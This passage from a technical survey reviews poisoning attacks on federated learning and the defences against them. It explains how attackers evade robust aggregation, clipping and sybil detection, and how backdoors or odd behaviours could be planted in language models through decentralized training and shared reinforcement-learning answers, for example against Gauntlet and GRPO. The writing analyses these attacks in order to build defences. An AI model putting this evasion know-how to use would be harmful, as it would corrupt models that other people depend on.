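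They concluded that an attacker could realistically rewrite the updates of at most 0.01% of clients, but could tamper with the data of perhaps 0.1%, since that doesn't require breaking into the phone's software. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost about $2.5 million to buy. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with plain averaging when those shares of clients are compromised.

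| Dataset | No attack | False data from 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues take these figures as evidence that even plain averaging is "highly robust", but that is hard to square with the right-hand column. They also say that an attack that lowered accuracy on FEMNIST from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially, and that the owner might never notice because it has nothing to compare the model with. By that standard, losses of nine and ten points are serious.

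The evidence that the danger is small is much stronger for servers with a simple defence. When attackers controlled 1% of the clients, a hundred times the realistic share for attacks that send false updates, robust aggregation kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings. A simple limit on the norm of each update protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did. Limiting how much data each client may use was also very effective against false data.

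They found that false data from institutions did no harm, even under plain averaging. They did not count false updates from institutions as a major risk either, reasoning that banks and hospitals sign contracts and have professionals look after their software. This argument is reasonable for outside intruders but weaker for a member that wants to hurt its competitors, as in FedThief. A contract deters such a member only if the others can show who sent the harmful update, and secure aggregation hides that.

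The argument from cost also depends on every malicious client being a hijacked device. Xie and colleagues reply that an attacker can use a laptop to run emulators, which are programs that imitate Android phones, and enrol them as fake clients. Their PoisonedFL attack suits this approach because its clients need no data and do no training. One computer could prepare an update and send it under many identities if the server accepted them.

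Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded attacks that use fake clients, or sybils, by assuming that a production system keeps them out. In their view, a company that lets in millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a server can tell a real phone from an emulated one. Android has a service that checks this, but neither paper measures how many emulated phones get past it.

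Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 honest clients, adding between 1% and 20% as many fake ones. On CIFAR-10, the damage grew with the number of fake clients, and 5%, or only 60 fake clients, was enough against most defences. Older attacks could not match this result even at 20%, except for MPAF against the norm bound.

These results are compatible with the reassuring ones from 2021. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks that choose each round's update separately, so their updates may cancel each other out, a problem PoisonedFL avoids. Xie and colleagues didn't test attackers with less than 1% of the clients. Under a norm bound, how far an attacker can move the model each round is proportional to its share of the updates. An attacker with 0.1% of the clients would need about 50 times as many rounds as one with 5% to move the model equally far, even if the honest clients' updates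 never counteracted the attack. Testing PoisonedFL at 0.1% would show whether persistence can make up for such a small share.

Xie and colleagues also varied how many clients the server drew per round, from 1% to all, and found almost no effect. The attacker still saw the model regularly in these tests, so they don't show that PoisonedFL works without such access. Fake clients made up a sixth of all clients, so even a sample of 14 contained at least one fake in about 92% of rounds. At the lowest share of fakes tested, 12 among 1,200 honest clients, the attacker would still have seen the model in about 72% of rounds.

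A real attacker would need far more fake identities than the 60 in the experiment. For ten million phones, 5% is half a million. Emulation makes each one easy to create, but the attacker would still have to enroll them all without being noticed. Xie and colleagues accept that their attack would be harder to carry out among institutions, which verify their partners before training starts.

### What the platforms offer

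A simple defence would help a good deal, but few platforms list one. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, only IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and the academic platform Flower name any protection against malicious updates, and all three include Krum. Krum is an unfortunate choice. When Shejwalkar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed, it reached 46.9% accuracy, against 86.6% for both plain averaging and the norm bound. Krum was also the rule under which CHAMP's backdoor worked every time.

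The gap may be somewhat smaller than it appears from the comparison. Twelve of the fourteen platforms offer differential privacy, which usually includes a norm bound, so an operator who turns it on for privacy may also get some protection against poisoning. Six of the platforms are only research simulators, and two of the eight meant for real use list a robust rule.

A platform's features are also only a rough guide to what companies run, because an operator can leave a defence switched off or add its own. Still, the table suggests that a company that adopts a standard platform unchanged will usually get plain averaging, the case in which Shejwalkar and colleagues measured losses of up to ten points.

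### Language models trained with strangers

Hospitals know their partners, and phone makers at least control the software that their customers run. Some recent projects have neither advantage because they train large language models over the internet on strangers' computers, and anyone with suitable hardware can join.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe their own training run, the largest such run they knew of. It produced a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The project, also known as Templar, coordinates its participants through the Bittensor blockchain. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the model scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre and released in 2023.

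These participants are clients in the sense used here, except that their training text is public, so there is no private data to steal. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used an average of 16.9 of these updates, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. At 30 training steps per round, the run had passed 3,600 rounds by step 110,000. A participant that stayed throughout would have been in much the same position as a hospital, with about 6% of the weight and a view of every intermediate model.

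A malicious participant would have seen more than a hospital does in one respect, because no server merges the updates in private. Participants upload their updates to online storage that the others can read, then download the selected ones and apply them to their own copies of the model. Each participant holds the entire model, unlike in systems that split it up. A participant can therefore read each selected update separately, whereas a hospital can work out only the others' average. Compression keeps only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values and rounds them coarsely, but the updates still show how much honest participants differ and what size of update is normal.

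A mechanism called Gauntlet decides whose updates count. A validator applies a participant's update $\Delta_t^k$ to the current model and measures how much the error falls on a small batch of text $B$:

$$s_k = \ell(w_t; B) - \ell(w_t + \Delta_t^k; B)$$

If the error falls from 2.50 to 2.47, the score is 0.03. The validator calculates this score twice, once with text it assigned to the participant and once with other text. Honest training should help more with the assigned text. If the update helps more with the other text, the participant gets a negative score, since it may have copied someone else's work. To save time, the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking of them all. It also runs quicker checks on everyone. The system rescales the updates by their median length so that no single update can dominate.

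*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), an earlier paper on Gauntlet, describes a run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model in which the system paid participants tokens in proportion to how useful each update was. Like an ordinary server, Gauntlet doesn't check how a participant produced the update. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), rewards depend only on analysis of the compressed updates.

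Gauntlet should deal well with crude attacks. A free rider that sends an update of zero earns nothing because it doesn't improve the model, whereas the payments Dorner and colleagues proposed might even have rewarded it. An update that damages the model gets a negative score if the validator tests it. The rescaling rules out model replacement in one round. Sybils take a lot of resources to run, because an attacker has to do useful work to stay among the 20.

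A backdoor is harder to catch because the score measures error on ordinary text, where a backdoor does not show. A participant could do most of its training honestly and add a small change that trains the model to respond to its trigger. As long as the update still lowered the error, the system would probably accept it and pay for it. The validator also announces whose updates it has chosen, so the attacker would know whether its update was accepted, which CHAMP's attacker had to estimate with a classifier. Nobody seems to have publicly tried this on Gauntlet. Lidin and colleagues evaluated the finished model on standard benchmarks, which a backdoored model would also pass. The number of excluded updates does not show how many attacks were attempted either, because the system also drops updates when a participant makes a mistake or the 20 places are full.

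Two other large projects reduced the risk by choosing their participants. Lidin and colleagues list INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model on Nous Research's Psyche network, as open only to approved participants. This makes the projects more like a group of hospitals, because participants can be identified and held responsible.

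### Poisoned answers instead of poisoned updates

After this first stage of training, developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a program rewards the correct answers, and training makes similar answers more likely. Participants can easily divide this work over the internet because they can exchange answers as plain text, which is far smaller than a model update. Each participant then trains its own copy of the model on everyone's answers.

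Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed that a malicious participant can exploit this. The method they attacked, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. An answer with reward $r_i$ receives the score

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that three of twelve answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Each correct answer then scores about +1.73. Training applies this one number to every word of the answer, including words that have nothing to do with its being correct. If the attacker supplied the three correct answers and put the same odd phrase in each, the honest models learn the phrase along with the arithmetic.

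In the experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and the models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters. The attacks also worked at 3 billion. Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. One rejects an answer if any of its words is not among the 50 to which the shared model assigns the highest probability at that point. The other uses a separate language model to check whether the answer is correct and free of anything malicious.

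| What the honest models learned | Effect without a defence | Likelihood check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| To insert an irrelevant phrase | In nearly all answers after 40 training steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| That 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Models unlearned it after about 50 steps |
| To load an outsider's code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
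| To give needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

All four attackers could supply only text, so none of them needed the freedom to send arbitrary updates. The attacker who inserted the phrase edited standard solutions and did not need to see the model. The long-answer attack did require access to the model, because the attacker asked it each question many times and submitted the longest correct answer. Neither defence stopped this attack, and the likelihood check was unlikely to, because it uses the same model that generated the answers. A length limit would help, but it would have to suit the task.

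Access to the model also helps an attacker when the organisers keep the correct answers secret. The attacker can have the model answer each question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. Blagoev and colleagues repeated two attacks this way, and both worked as well as they had with the correct answers.

The attacker's influence depends on how the participants divide the work. If they all answer the same questions, the poisoned answers compete with honest ones, and the attack fails when the attacker supplies very few. If each participant picks its own questions, the attacker supplies the whole group of answers to each question it picks, so it controls what each answer is compared with. In that setup, the false sum spread almost as well even when the attacker did only a small share of the work.

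The judge let through fewer than 4% of the poisoned answers in a separate test, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions. A larger judge accepted 96% of the good solutions but missed 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge, and Blagoev and colleagues expect that some could. They also propose, but do not build, a check in which all participants hold identical models and share their random seeds, so that each can recompute the others' answers exactly and reject any that differ.

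As of November 2025, Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active system that paid strangers for this kind of reinforcement learning. They knew only of test deployments.

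## Can the server defend itself against a client that watches and adapts?

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum process each round separately, so small biases that pass their checks can add up across rounds, as PoisonedFL showed.

An older attack called ALIE ("a little is enough") shows how small the bias can be. For each parameter, the attacker works out the average and the spread of the honest updates, and sends a value that lies a fixed fraction of the spread away from the average. With five malicious clients among 25, ALIE's formula sets that fraction at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Under plain averaging, the five together shift the result by only 0.05 standard deviations per round, while chance differences between the honest clients shift it by about 0.18. Over 100 rounds, however, the attacker's shifts add up to 5 standard deviations. The chance shifts add up to only about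 1.8, because they point up as often as down. (This leaves out the honest clients' later training, which pulls the model back.)

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, checked that the damage comes from biased updates accumulating. They ran ALIE against the trimmed mean but reversed its direction every round. The model trained normally, although each biased update was as large as before.

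### Why the server needs a memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) that this weakness affects every rule that would give the same result if someone shuffled the senders' names in each round. This includes every rule that uses only the current round's updates.

A small example shows why such rules fail. Suppose 100 clients each report one number per round, and the server wants the average of the honest clients' numbers. In one case, all the clients are honest, and each reports 1 in a tenth of the rounds and 0 in the rest, so the right answer is 0.1. In the other, 90 honest clients always report 0 and ten malicious ones always report 1, so the right answer is 0. Either way, the server receives about ninety 0s and ten 1s every round. If it doesn't keep track of who sent what, it has to give the same answer in both cases, so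 it must be wrong in at least one. If it does keep track, then after 100 rounds it will have received about ten 1s from every client in the first case, and a hundred 1s from each of the ten malicious clients in the second.

In the general result, the model's remaining error cannot fall below the order of

$$\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $p$ is the share of malicious clients, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest clients' gradients and $\mu$ measures how sharply the error function curves around its minimum. The number of rounds does not appear in the formula, so longer training does not help.

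The malicious clients in the example do not watch anything. They only have to be persistent, like the fake clients in PoisonedFL.

### Client momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy has two parts. Each honest client keeps a running average of its own gradients, called its momentum, and sends that instead of the latest gradient $g_i$:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,m_i$$

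With $\beta = 0.99$, this averages over roughly the last 100 rounds. The honest clients' chance differences largely cancel, which shrinks their spread to a tenth or less, but a steady bias remains. An ALIE attacker has to stay within a fixed fraction of the spread, so it must make its bias ten times smaller. Over 100 rounds, the bias then adds up to 0.5 of the original standard deviations instead of 5.

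The second part is centred clipping. The server takes its result from the previous round, $v_{t-1}$, as the centre and limits how far any client can pull away from it:

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v_{t-1})\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v_{t-1}\rVert}\right)$$

In the earlier example with one parameter, four honest clients sent −0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the attacker sent 30. If the previous result was 0.15 and the radius $\tau$ is 0.5, the server reduces the 30 to 0.65 and gets an average of 0.21. An ordinary norm bound limits values in the same way, but around zero. Centring the limit on the last result allows a smaller radius, because honest momentum changes little from round to round.

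Centred clipping also avoids a weakness of some older rules. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier without any attackers, on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Rules based on the median treated all but the two most common digits as outliers. Those two digits made up 75% of the data, so the rules reached only 75% accuracy, while centred clipping was not limited to that level.

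With momentum, the lower bound no longer applies. Ignoring constants, the average squared length of the gradient, which is zero where honest training would come to rest, falls in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + p\right)}$$

over $T$ rounds. With 25 clients and a tenth of them malicious, the server would need about 3.5 times as many rounds as it would without attackers to reach the same level.

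The guarantee for centred clipping holds only if at most 10% of clients are malicious, the same clients are malicious throughout, and all clients' data come from the same distribution. One of its constants is 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to improve. If the attacker could change identities every round, the lower bound would apply to every possible algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is natural for hospitals, but a phone that takes part only once has no history to average.

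In the original tests of centred clipping with momentum, five of 25 clients were malicious, twice the share that the proof covers. The method still brought a CIFAR-10 model close to its normal accuracy under the ALIE attack. None of the attacks tested used the last global model to find the clipping centre.

### How the same history helps the attacker

The server cannot keep the centre secret, because it moves the model by $-\eta\,v_t$ and then broadcasts the model. Any client that knows the learning rate $\eta$ and has two consecutive versions can compute

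$$v_{t-1} = \frac{w_{t-1} - w_t}{\eta}$$

Özfatura and colleagues exploit this in an attack called ROP. The malicious client starts from $v_{t-1}$ and adds a push at right angles to the direction in which the model has been moving. Centred clipping limits the length of a deviation but not its direction, so a push no longer than the radius passes in full. Because momentum makes the model's direction change slowly, the direction at right angles to it also changes slowly, and successive pushes add up.

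Checking the direction of updates would not obviously help. With a radius of 1 and $\beta = 0.9$, the malicious updates had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with the reference (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). The honest clients' average had a similarity of only 0.07, so the honest average looked more like the outlier.

The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models when five of 25 clients were malicious and all clients drew their data from the same distribution.

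| Client momentum | Centred clipping, ALIE | Centred clipping, ROP | Trimmed mean, ALIE | Trimmed mean, ROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 22.8% | 49.6% | 60.7% |
| $\beta = 0.9$ | 80.1% | 46.2% | 71.8% | 61.9% |
| $\beta = 0.99$ | 84.6% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 65.9% |

Momentum helps against both attacks, but it nearly cancels ALIE and leaves ROP with most of its effect.

The paper's subtitle refers to the "fall" of centred clipping, which is a little too strong. With $\beta = 0.99$, accuracy under ROP was 85.1% with one malicious client, 79.6% with two and 65.9% with three. The 10% guarantee covers at most two of the 25 clients, so the collapse with three happened outside it. Within that limit, the attack lowered accuracy by about seven points. The condition on the data matters just as much. When the clients' data differed, two malicious clients using ROP reduced accuracy to 51.1%,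 compared with 84.0% under ALIE.

By default, ROP's attacker also knows the honest clients' current momentum, which a real client would not. This knowledge plays only a small part in the attack. The attacker makes its perturbation perpendicular to a reference vector, and the honest clients' current momentum supplies only a tenth of that vector. Özfatura and colleagues report that a version using only the broadcast history was also "quite effective".

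### Comparing clients with one another

A server can also use clients' past updates to look for sybils. FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, relies on the observation that sybils share a goal while honest clients have different data. Over many rounds, the sybils' updates should therefore resemble one another more than the honest clients' updates do.

The server adds up everything each client has sent, $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_t^i$, and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. A client's provisional weight is one minus its similarity to its closest match:

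$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\,\cos(H_i, H_j)$$

The server then makes three corrections. First, it reduces the similarity between an honest-looking client and a more suspicious one, so that an honest client does not lose its weight because sybils happen to resemble it. Second, it rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. Third, it pushes high weights towards 1 and low ones towards 0, because an attacker could otherwise make up for a small weight by adding sybils. If two sybils have a similarity of 0.98 and all other pairs score 0.1, the sybils' provisional weight is 0.02 and the honest clients' is 0.9. After the corrections, these become 0 and 1.

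FoolsGold does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and it works better the more sybils there are. On MNIST, it withstood 990 sybils against ten honest clients. It does little against a single attacker, because no other client sends matching updates, and CHAMP's results also showed this weakness. Fung and colleagues combined it with Multi-Krum to handle single attackers.

The FoolsGold paper also describes an attack on its own defence, in which two sybils add the same random noise with opposite signs. The noise makes their updates look different but cancels in the sum. FoolsGold counters this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's answers. On MNIST, the attack failed once the server compared less than 10% of the parameters. At around 1%, honest clients began to look alike too, and accuracy fell.

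In a second attack, the sybils compute how similar their own histories are. They send poisoned updates only while the similarity is below a threshold, and harmless noise otherwise. A low threshold keeps them hidden, but they then send noise most of the time. At a threshold of 0.01, the attacker needs at least ten sybils for every honest client whose data oppose its goal, whereas without FoolsGold it only has to outnumber those clients. At thresholds above about 0.27, FoolsGold stops the attack altogether.

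That makes the attack harder but not impossible, particularly for someone who can easily create fake clients. The figure of ten comes from measuring how often two sybils could poison, not from a run in which ten sybils took over a model. The sybils also don't know how many honest clients oppose them, so they cannot easily choose the right threshold.

This attacker adapts mainly to its own past messages and needs the global model only to estimate which parameters the server compares. Fung and colleagues did not test sybils that measured their success on each new model and adjusted the threshold to match. Xie and colleagues attacked eight defences with PoisonedFL, but FoolsGold was not among them. FoolsGold might work well against PoisonedFL's fake clients, because they all send the same update, unless they added noise that cancels out across the clients.

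### Checking each client against its own past

FLDetector compares a client with its earlier self. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector* (not the Zhangs of Neurotoxin and A3FL), reasoned that an honest client's gradient should change only as much as the model's movement explains. If $g_i^t$ is the gradient that client $i$ reports in round $t$, the server predicts

$$\hat{g}_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat{B}^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

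where $\hat{B}^t$ is an estimate of the error function's curvature, which the server derives from recent global models and uses for all clients. The distance between prediction and report, averaged over several rounds, is the client's suspicion score. If the scores fall into separate groups, the server removes the clients in the more suspicious group and starts training again without them.

Suppose a model has one parameter and an honest client's gradient is $2(w - 3)$. At $w = 1$ the client reports −4. The model then moves to 1.5, so the server predicts $-4 + 2 \times 0.5 = -3$, which is what the client reports. If a malicious client sends 5 and then −5, its second report differs from the server's prediction of 6 by 11. But if it sends 5 both times, the difference is only 1, and it shrinks to 0.1 if the model moves by 0.05 instead of 0.5. Honest clients that train on random batches may well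 differ from their predictions by more.

FLDetector checks whether a client's updates are consistent over time, so a client that attacks consistently can pass. Zhang and colleagues report that FLDetector also caught attacks tailored to it, but it classified all of PoisonedFL's clients, which keep to one direction throughout, as honest. On MNIST, Xie and colleagues found that FLDetector stopped the Fang attack completely, leaving the error at 4.72%, but the error rose to 90.02% under PoisonedFL. Min-Max and Min-Sum, two attacks that don't keep to one direction, raised it to 95.21% and 99.65%. In both, the attacker sees every honest update and keeps its own updates within their spread.

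A server that knew about PoisonedFL could do the opposite and look for clients whose updates keep the same pattern of plus and minus signs for too long. Xie and colleagues tried this, then let the attacker flip a small, random part of the pattern each round. If the attacker flips 10% of the signs, a parameter receives on average nine pushes in the intended direction for every one against it, so the attack keeps 80% of its force. They found that flipping signs weakened the attack only slightly.

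### Limits that hold whatever the attacker knows

All the defences so far try to recognise malicious behaviour, and an attacker who knows the test can adjust its behaviour to pass. Other methods limit what a client can do, whether or not it is malicious.

The simplest defense is a norm bound, which limits the length of each client's update. With a limit of 0.5, five malicious clients among 100 can move the model by no more than 0.025 per round, whatever updates they send. But if they attack in every round, they can move it by up to 25 over 1,000 rounds, which is 50 times the length of the longest update the server accepts.

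Differential privacy can limit a malicious client's effect on the whole training run. The definition given earlier compares training with and without one client's data. In federated learning, the comparison also covers whatever that client sends, as long as the server shortens the client's updates and adds enough noise. Suppose honest training produces a model with a particular flaw 1% of the time. With one malicious client, the probability is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as high, plus $\delta$. Ignoring $\delta$, that is about 2.7% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 20% for $\varepsilon = 3$. For $\varepsilon = 5$ the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the probability. The guarantee weakens quickly with more malicious clients, because $k$ of them multiply $\varepsilon$ by $k$. In this example, five sybils at $\varepsilon = 1$ also push the bound above 100%.

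The guarantee covers a client that watches the model and changes its plans. Let $o_1, \dots, o_T$ be the models that the server sends out, $P$ their probability with the malicious client present and $P'$ their probability without it. Leaving $\delta$ aside,

$$\frac{P(o_1,\dots,o_T)}{P'(o_1,\dots,o_T)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(o_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})}{P'(o_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})} \le e^{\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T}$$

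Each factor describes one round, given all earlier rounds. The honest clients respond to the same past in the same way, so the two cases differ only in what the malicious client sends now. The noise keeps the factor below $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ for every update the client could send, so the bound holds whether the client chose its update before training or after studying all the earlier models. This property, called adaptive composition, requires fresh noise in every round, in an amount that the server sets without trusting the client.

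Adding up the $\varepsilon_t$ gives a looser bound than necessary. For 100 rounds at $\varepsilon_t = 0.1$, the standard sharper formula gives a total of about 5.9 instead of 10, if one accepts an extra 1-in-100,000 chance that the bound fails.

The price is accuracy, and small groups pay the most. Suppose the server adds noise with a standard deviation of $s\tau$ to every parameter of the summed updates, where $\tau$ is the length limit. After division by the number of clients $n$, the noise in a model with $d$ parameters has a length of about

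$$\frac{s\,\tau\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

With $s = 1$, a million parameters and 1,000 clients per round, the noise has length $\tau$, the maximum length of the honest average. Training may still work, because the noise spreads over all directions and partly cancels over many rounds. With ten hospitals, the noise is 100 times longer. Since each hospital joins every round, its influence also builds up. By the calculation in the section on hidden intermediate models, $s$ has to be about 32 to keep the signal-to-noise ratio at 1 across 1,000 rounds. The hospitals would have to train a much smaller model or accept a much weaker guarantee.

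A server may also clip and add noise without reaching any useful guarantee. Neves's backdoors got through a defence of that kind.

Certified defences guarantee that an individual prediction will not change as long as the number of malicious clients stays within a limit. FLCert trains a separate model on each group of clients and has the models vote. A malicious client that belongs to only one group can corrupt at most one model, whatever it knows and sends. Suppose eight of ten models classify an image as a 7 and two classify it as a 1. Two malicious clients can at most change the vote to six against four, so the prediction stays the same, but three could produce a tie. A unanimous vote of ten withstands only four malicious clients. Xie and colleagues used 240 fake clients, enough to put about 24 in every group, so the guarantee no longer applied.

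The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the models in their experiments got wrong.

| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.11 | 90.02 | 8.67 | 99.34 |
| Norm bound | 2.33 | 90.26 | 8.26 | 70.72 |
| FLCert | 3.34 | 88.06 | 18.32 | 43.56 |

When there is no attack, the norm bound barely raises the error, while FLCert more than doubles it on Purchase because each of its models learns from only a tenth of the clients. FLCert also gave the best protection of the three defenses on that dataset, but its guarantee can't explain that result because there were far more attackers than it covers.

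### Defences that the attacker cannot predict

ROP works because the centre of the clipping is public, so Özfatura and colleagues proposed a version of clipping that keeps the centre hidden. The server ranks the clients by how closely they follow the previous result, then randomly forms small groups that each mix clients from different parts of the ranking. It processes the groups in turn, moving the centre after each one. A malicious client cannot know which group it will be in or which centre the server will use for it.

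With a momentum of 0.9, this brought accuracy back close to normal under ROP and the other attacks tested. ROP does exploit the broadcast history, but it was aimed at the old, fixed centre, and nobody had redesigned it for the new rule, which still uses the public centre for the first group. Özfatura and colleagues also note that the method weakens when malicious clients spread across the ranking, because several of them can then land in the same group.

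Fung and colleagues suggested something similar for FoolsGold, which could compare random parts of the clients' updates or histories. They did not test it.

How much randomness helps depends on how precisely the attacker has to tune its updates. Suppose a server rejects every update longer than 1.0. An attacker who knows this can send updates of length 1.0 every time. If the server instead draws a new limit each round, uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, it accepts an update of length $x$ in that range with probability $1.5 - x$. The attacker's best choice is 0.75, which succeeds three quarters of the time and gives an average push of 0.56 per round. This is almost half less than before, but the attacker can still push in the same direction for the whole run. The random limit also rejects some of the honest clients' longer updates.

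### The conflict with secure aggregation

FoolsGold and FLDetector both need each client's updates separately over many rounds, so Fung and colleagues assume that the server does not use secure aggregation. The randomised version of centred clipping also conflicts with secure aggregation, because the server has to rank the clients.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe ordinary centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation, because the server can clip each update using only that update and the public centre, then sum the results. But if the server may see only the sum, each device has to clip its own update before encrypting it, and a malicious client can skip that step. To prevent this, the protocol would have to make each client prove that its update is short enough without revealing the update. The norm bound and the clipping behind differential privacy need the same kind of proof,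 since malicious clients could otherwise ignore them too.

FLCert fits better in principle because it needs one model per group, so the server could use secure aggregation within each group and see only the group totals. Even a client that ignored every rule could ruin only its own group's model.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Newer defences are mostly attempts to better distinguish malicious updates from honest ones, and they are tested mainly against attackers that do not learn from feedback.

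*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) converts each update into a string of letters that stand for ranges of values, which removes small fluctuations and makes large differences stand out. The server then groups the clients by similarity and, if it finds two groups, excludes the smaller one. Next, it takes the most common value of each parameter among the remaining clients. Mármol Campos and colleagues tested it against attacks up to "adaptive optimization-based strategies", including Min-Max and Min-Sum. These attacks fit each update to the honest updates of the same round, but they do not check what earlier updates did to the global model. Excluding the smaller group also assumes that the attacker has not created enough sybils to be in the larger one.

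*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) has the server learn what normal updates look like in an opening phase and then reject any that do not fit. In tests, this defence improved accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65%. However, the attackers in those tests only mislabelled their data and made no use of feedback. The opening phase must also be free of attackers. A malicious client could behave honestly until that phase ends, and it would lose little by waiting because backdoors planted late last longer anyway.

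The most recent of the three, CRAFT, uses the compression that many systems apply to save bandwidth. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, found that malicious updates often respond to compression differently from honest ones. The server compresses every update again in a standard way and records five quantities, including the error this introduces and the reduction in size. It then computes a weighted median, giving less weight to clients far from the majority on these measures. When nine of 25 clients were malicious and all clients had similar data, CRAFT was the most accurate method in seven of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others.

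Shome and Eiers allow their attackers to know the current global model, but they describe the six attacks they used as standard, not as learning from the server's reactions. CRAFT computes its weights from the current round alone, so it belongs to the class of rules for which Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some error always remains. A client that kept its compression measurements near the majority's could still add a small bias every round.

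## Can the model be kept from the clients, and what would be lost?

The defences described so far leave the global model readable and try to limit what a client can do with it. A server could hide the model instead, but clients would still need a way to compute with it. Avent and colleagues described two. The client can train inside hardware its owner cannot inspect, or it can compute on a model that stays encrypted. Google has since put a third arrangement into production, in which phones upload encrypted data once and sealed hardware at the server trains the model.

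### Sealed hardware on the client's machine

A trusted execution environment can produce an attestation, a statement signed by the processor identifying the program running inside it. The server asks for this attestation before it sends the global model. If the program is the expected one, the server encrypts the model so that only that program can decrypt it. The program trains on the client's data and encrypts the update before returning it, so the machine's owner sees the model and the update only in encrypted form.

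The client then cannot read the model, and it cannot write its own update, because the server knows which program produced the update. It can still choose the data, and *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) points out that the protected area cannot guarantee that the client's local data are uncorrupted. A malicious client can therefore still use the same method as Fung and colleagues' sybils, which made a model misclassify a whole class of digits using only mislabelled images.

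Avent and colleagues doubted that many phones had suitable hardware, or that it was powerful enough for training. PPFL, an early system for Arm's TrustZone, had so little protected memory that it trained the network one layer at a time and took three times as long. The slowdown on servers is now much smaller. In *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, Casella (2025) timed 100 rounds with three clients and two image classifiers, the larger of which had 11 million parameters. Intel's older SGX technology, which seals off a single application, added 60% to 110% to the running time. The newer TDX, which seals off a whole virtual machine, added 13% to 47%. Both ranges include the time spent encrypting network traffic.

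TDX, the cheaper technology, is less suited to hiding a model from a client. Casella notes that it requires trusting the operating system inside the virtual machine, all its applications and its administrators. This suits a hospital that rents a cloud machine and wants to keep the cloud company out. But if the model must be hidden from the hospital, and hospital staff administer the virtual machine, they could read it. The server would have to require a virtual machine that gives the hospital no such access, and check this through the attestation.

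Phones may become better able to hide the model from their owners. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arm's successor to TrustZone added at most 22% to the time needed to run models, including chat assistants. But the tests ran finished models, and training takes more memory and computation.

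### Calculating on an encrypted model

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose a model has one weight, 2, and a client has a record with input 3 and correct answer 5. The client receives only $\mathrm{Enc}(2)$, the encrypted weight. The gradient of the squared error is

$$2\,(w x - y)\,x = 2 \times (2 \times 3 - 5) \times 3 = 6$$

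and because this takes only subtraction and multiplication, the client can compute $\mathrm{Enc}(6)$ without learning the weight, the prediction or the gradient. Neural networks also contain functions that are not sums or products, and the designers replace these with polynomials that approximate them. Each ciphertext withstands only a limited number of multiplications in a row before a slow operation called bootstrapping has to refresh it.

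In Avent and colleagues' version, the server holds the decryption key, so it could decrypt each client's update unless the protocol forces it to add the updates up first. *POSEIDON* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) splits the key among the clients, so the model can be decrypted only if all of them take part. The table gives its training times and accuracies, along with two models for comparison, an unencrypted one trained on all the clients' data in one place and one that a single client trains alone.

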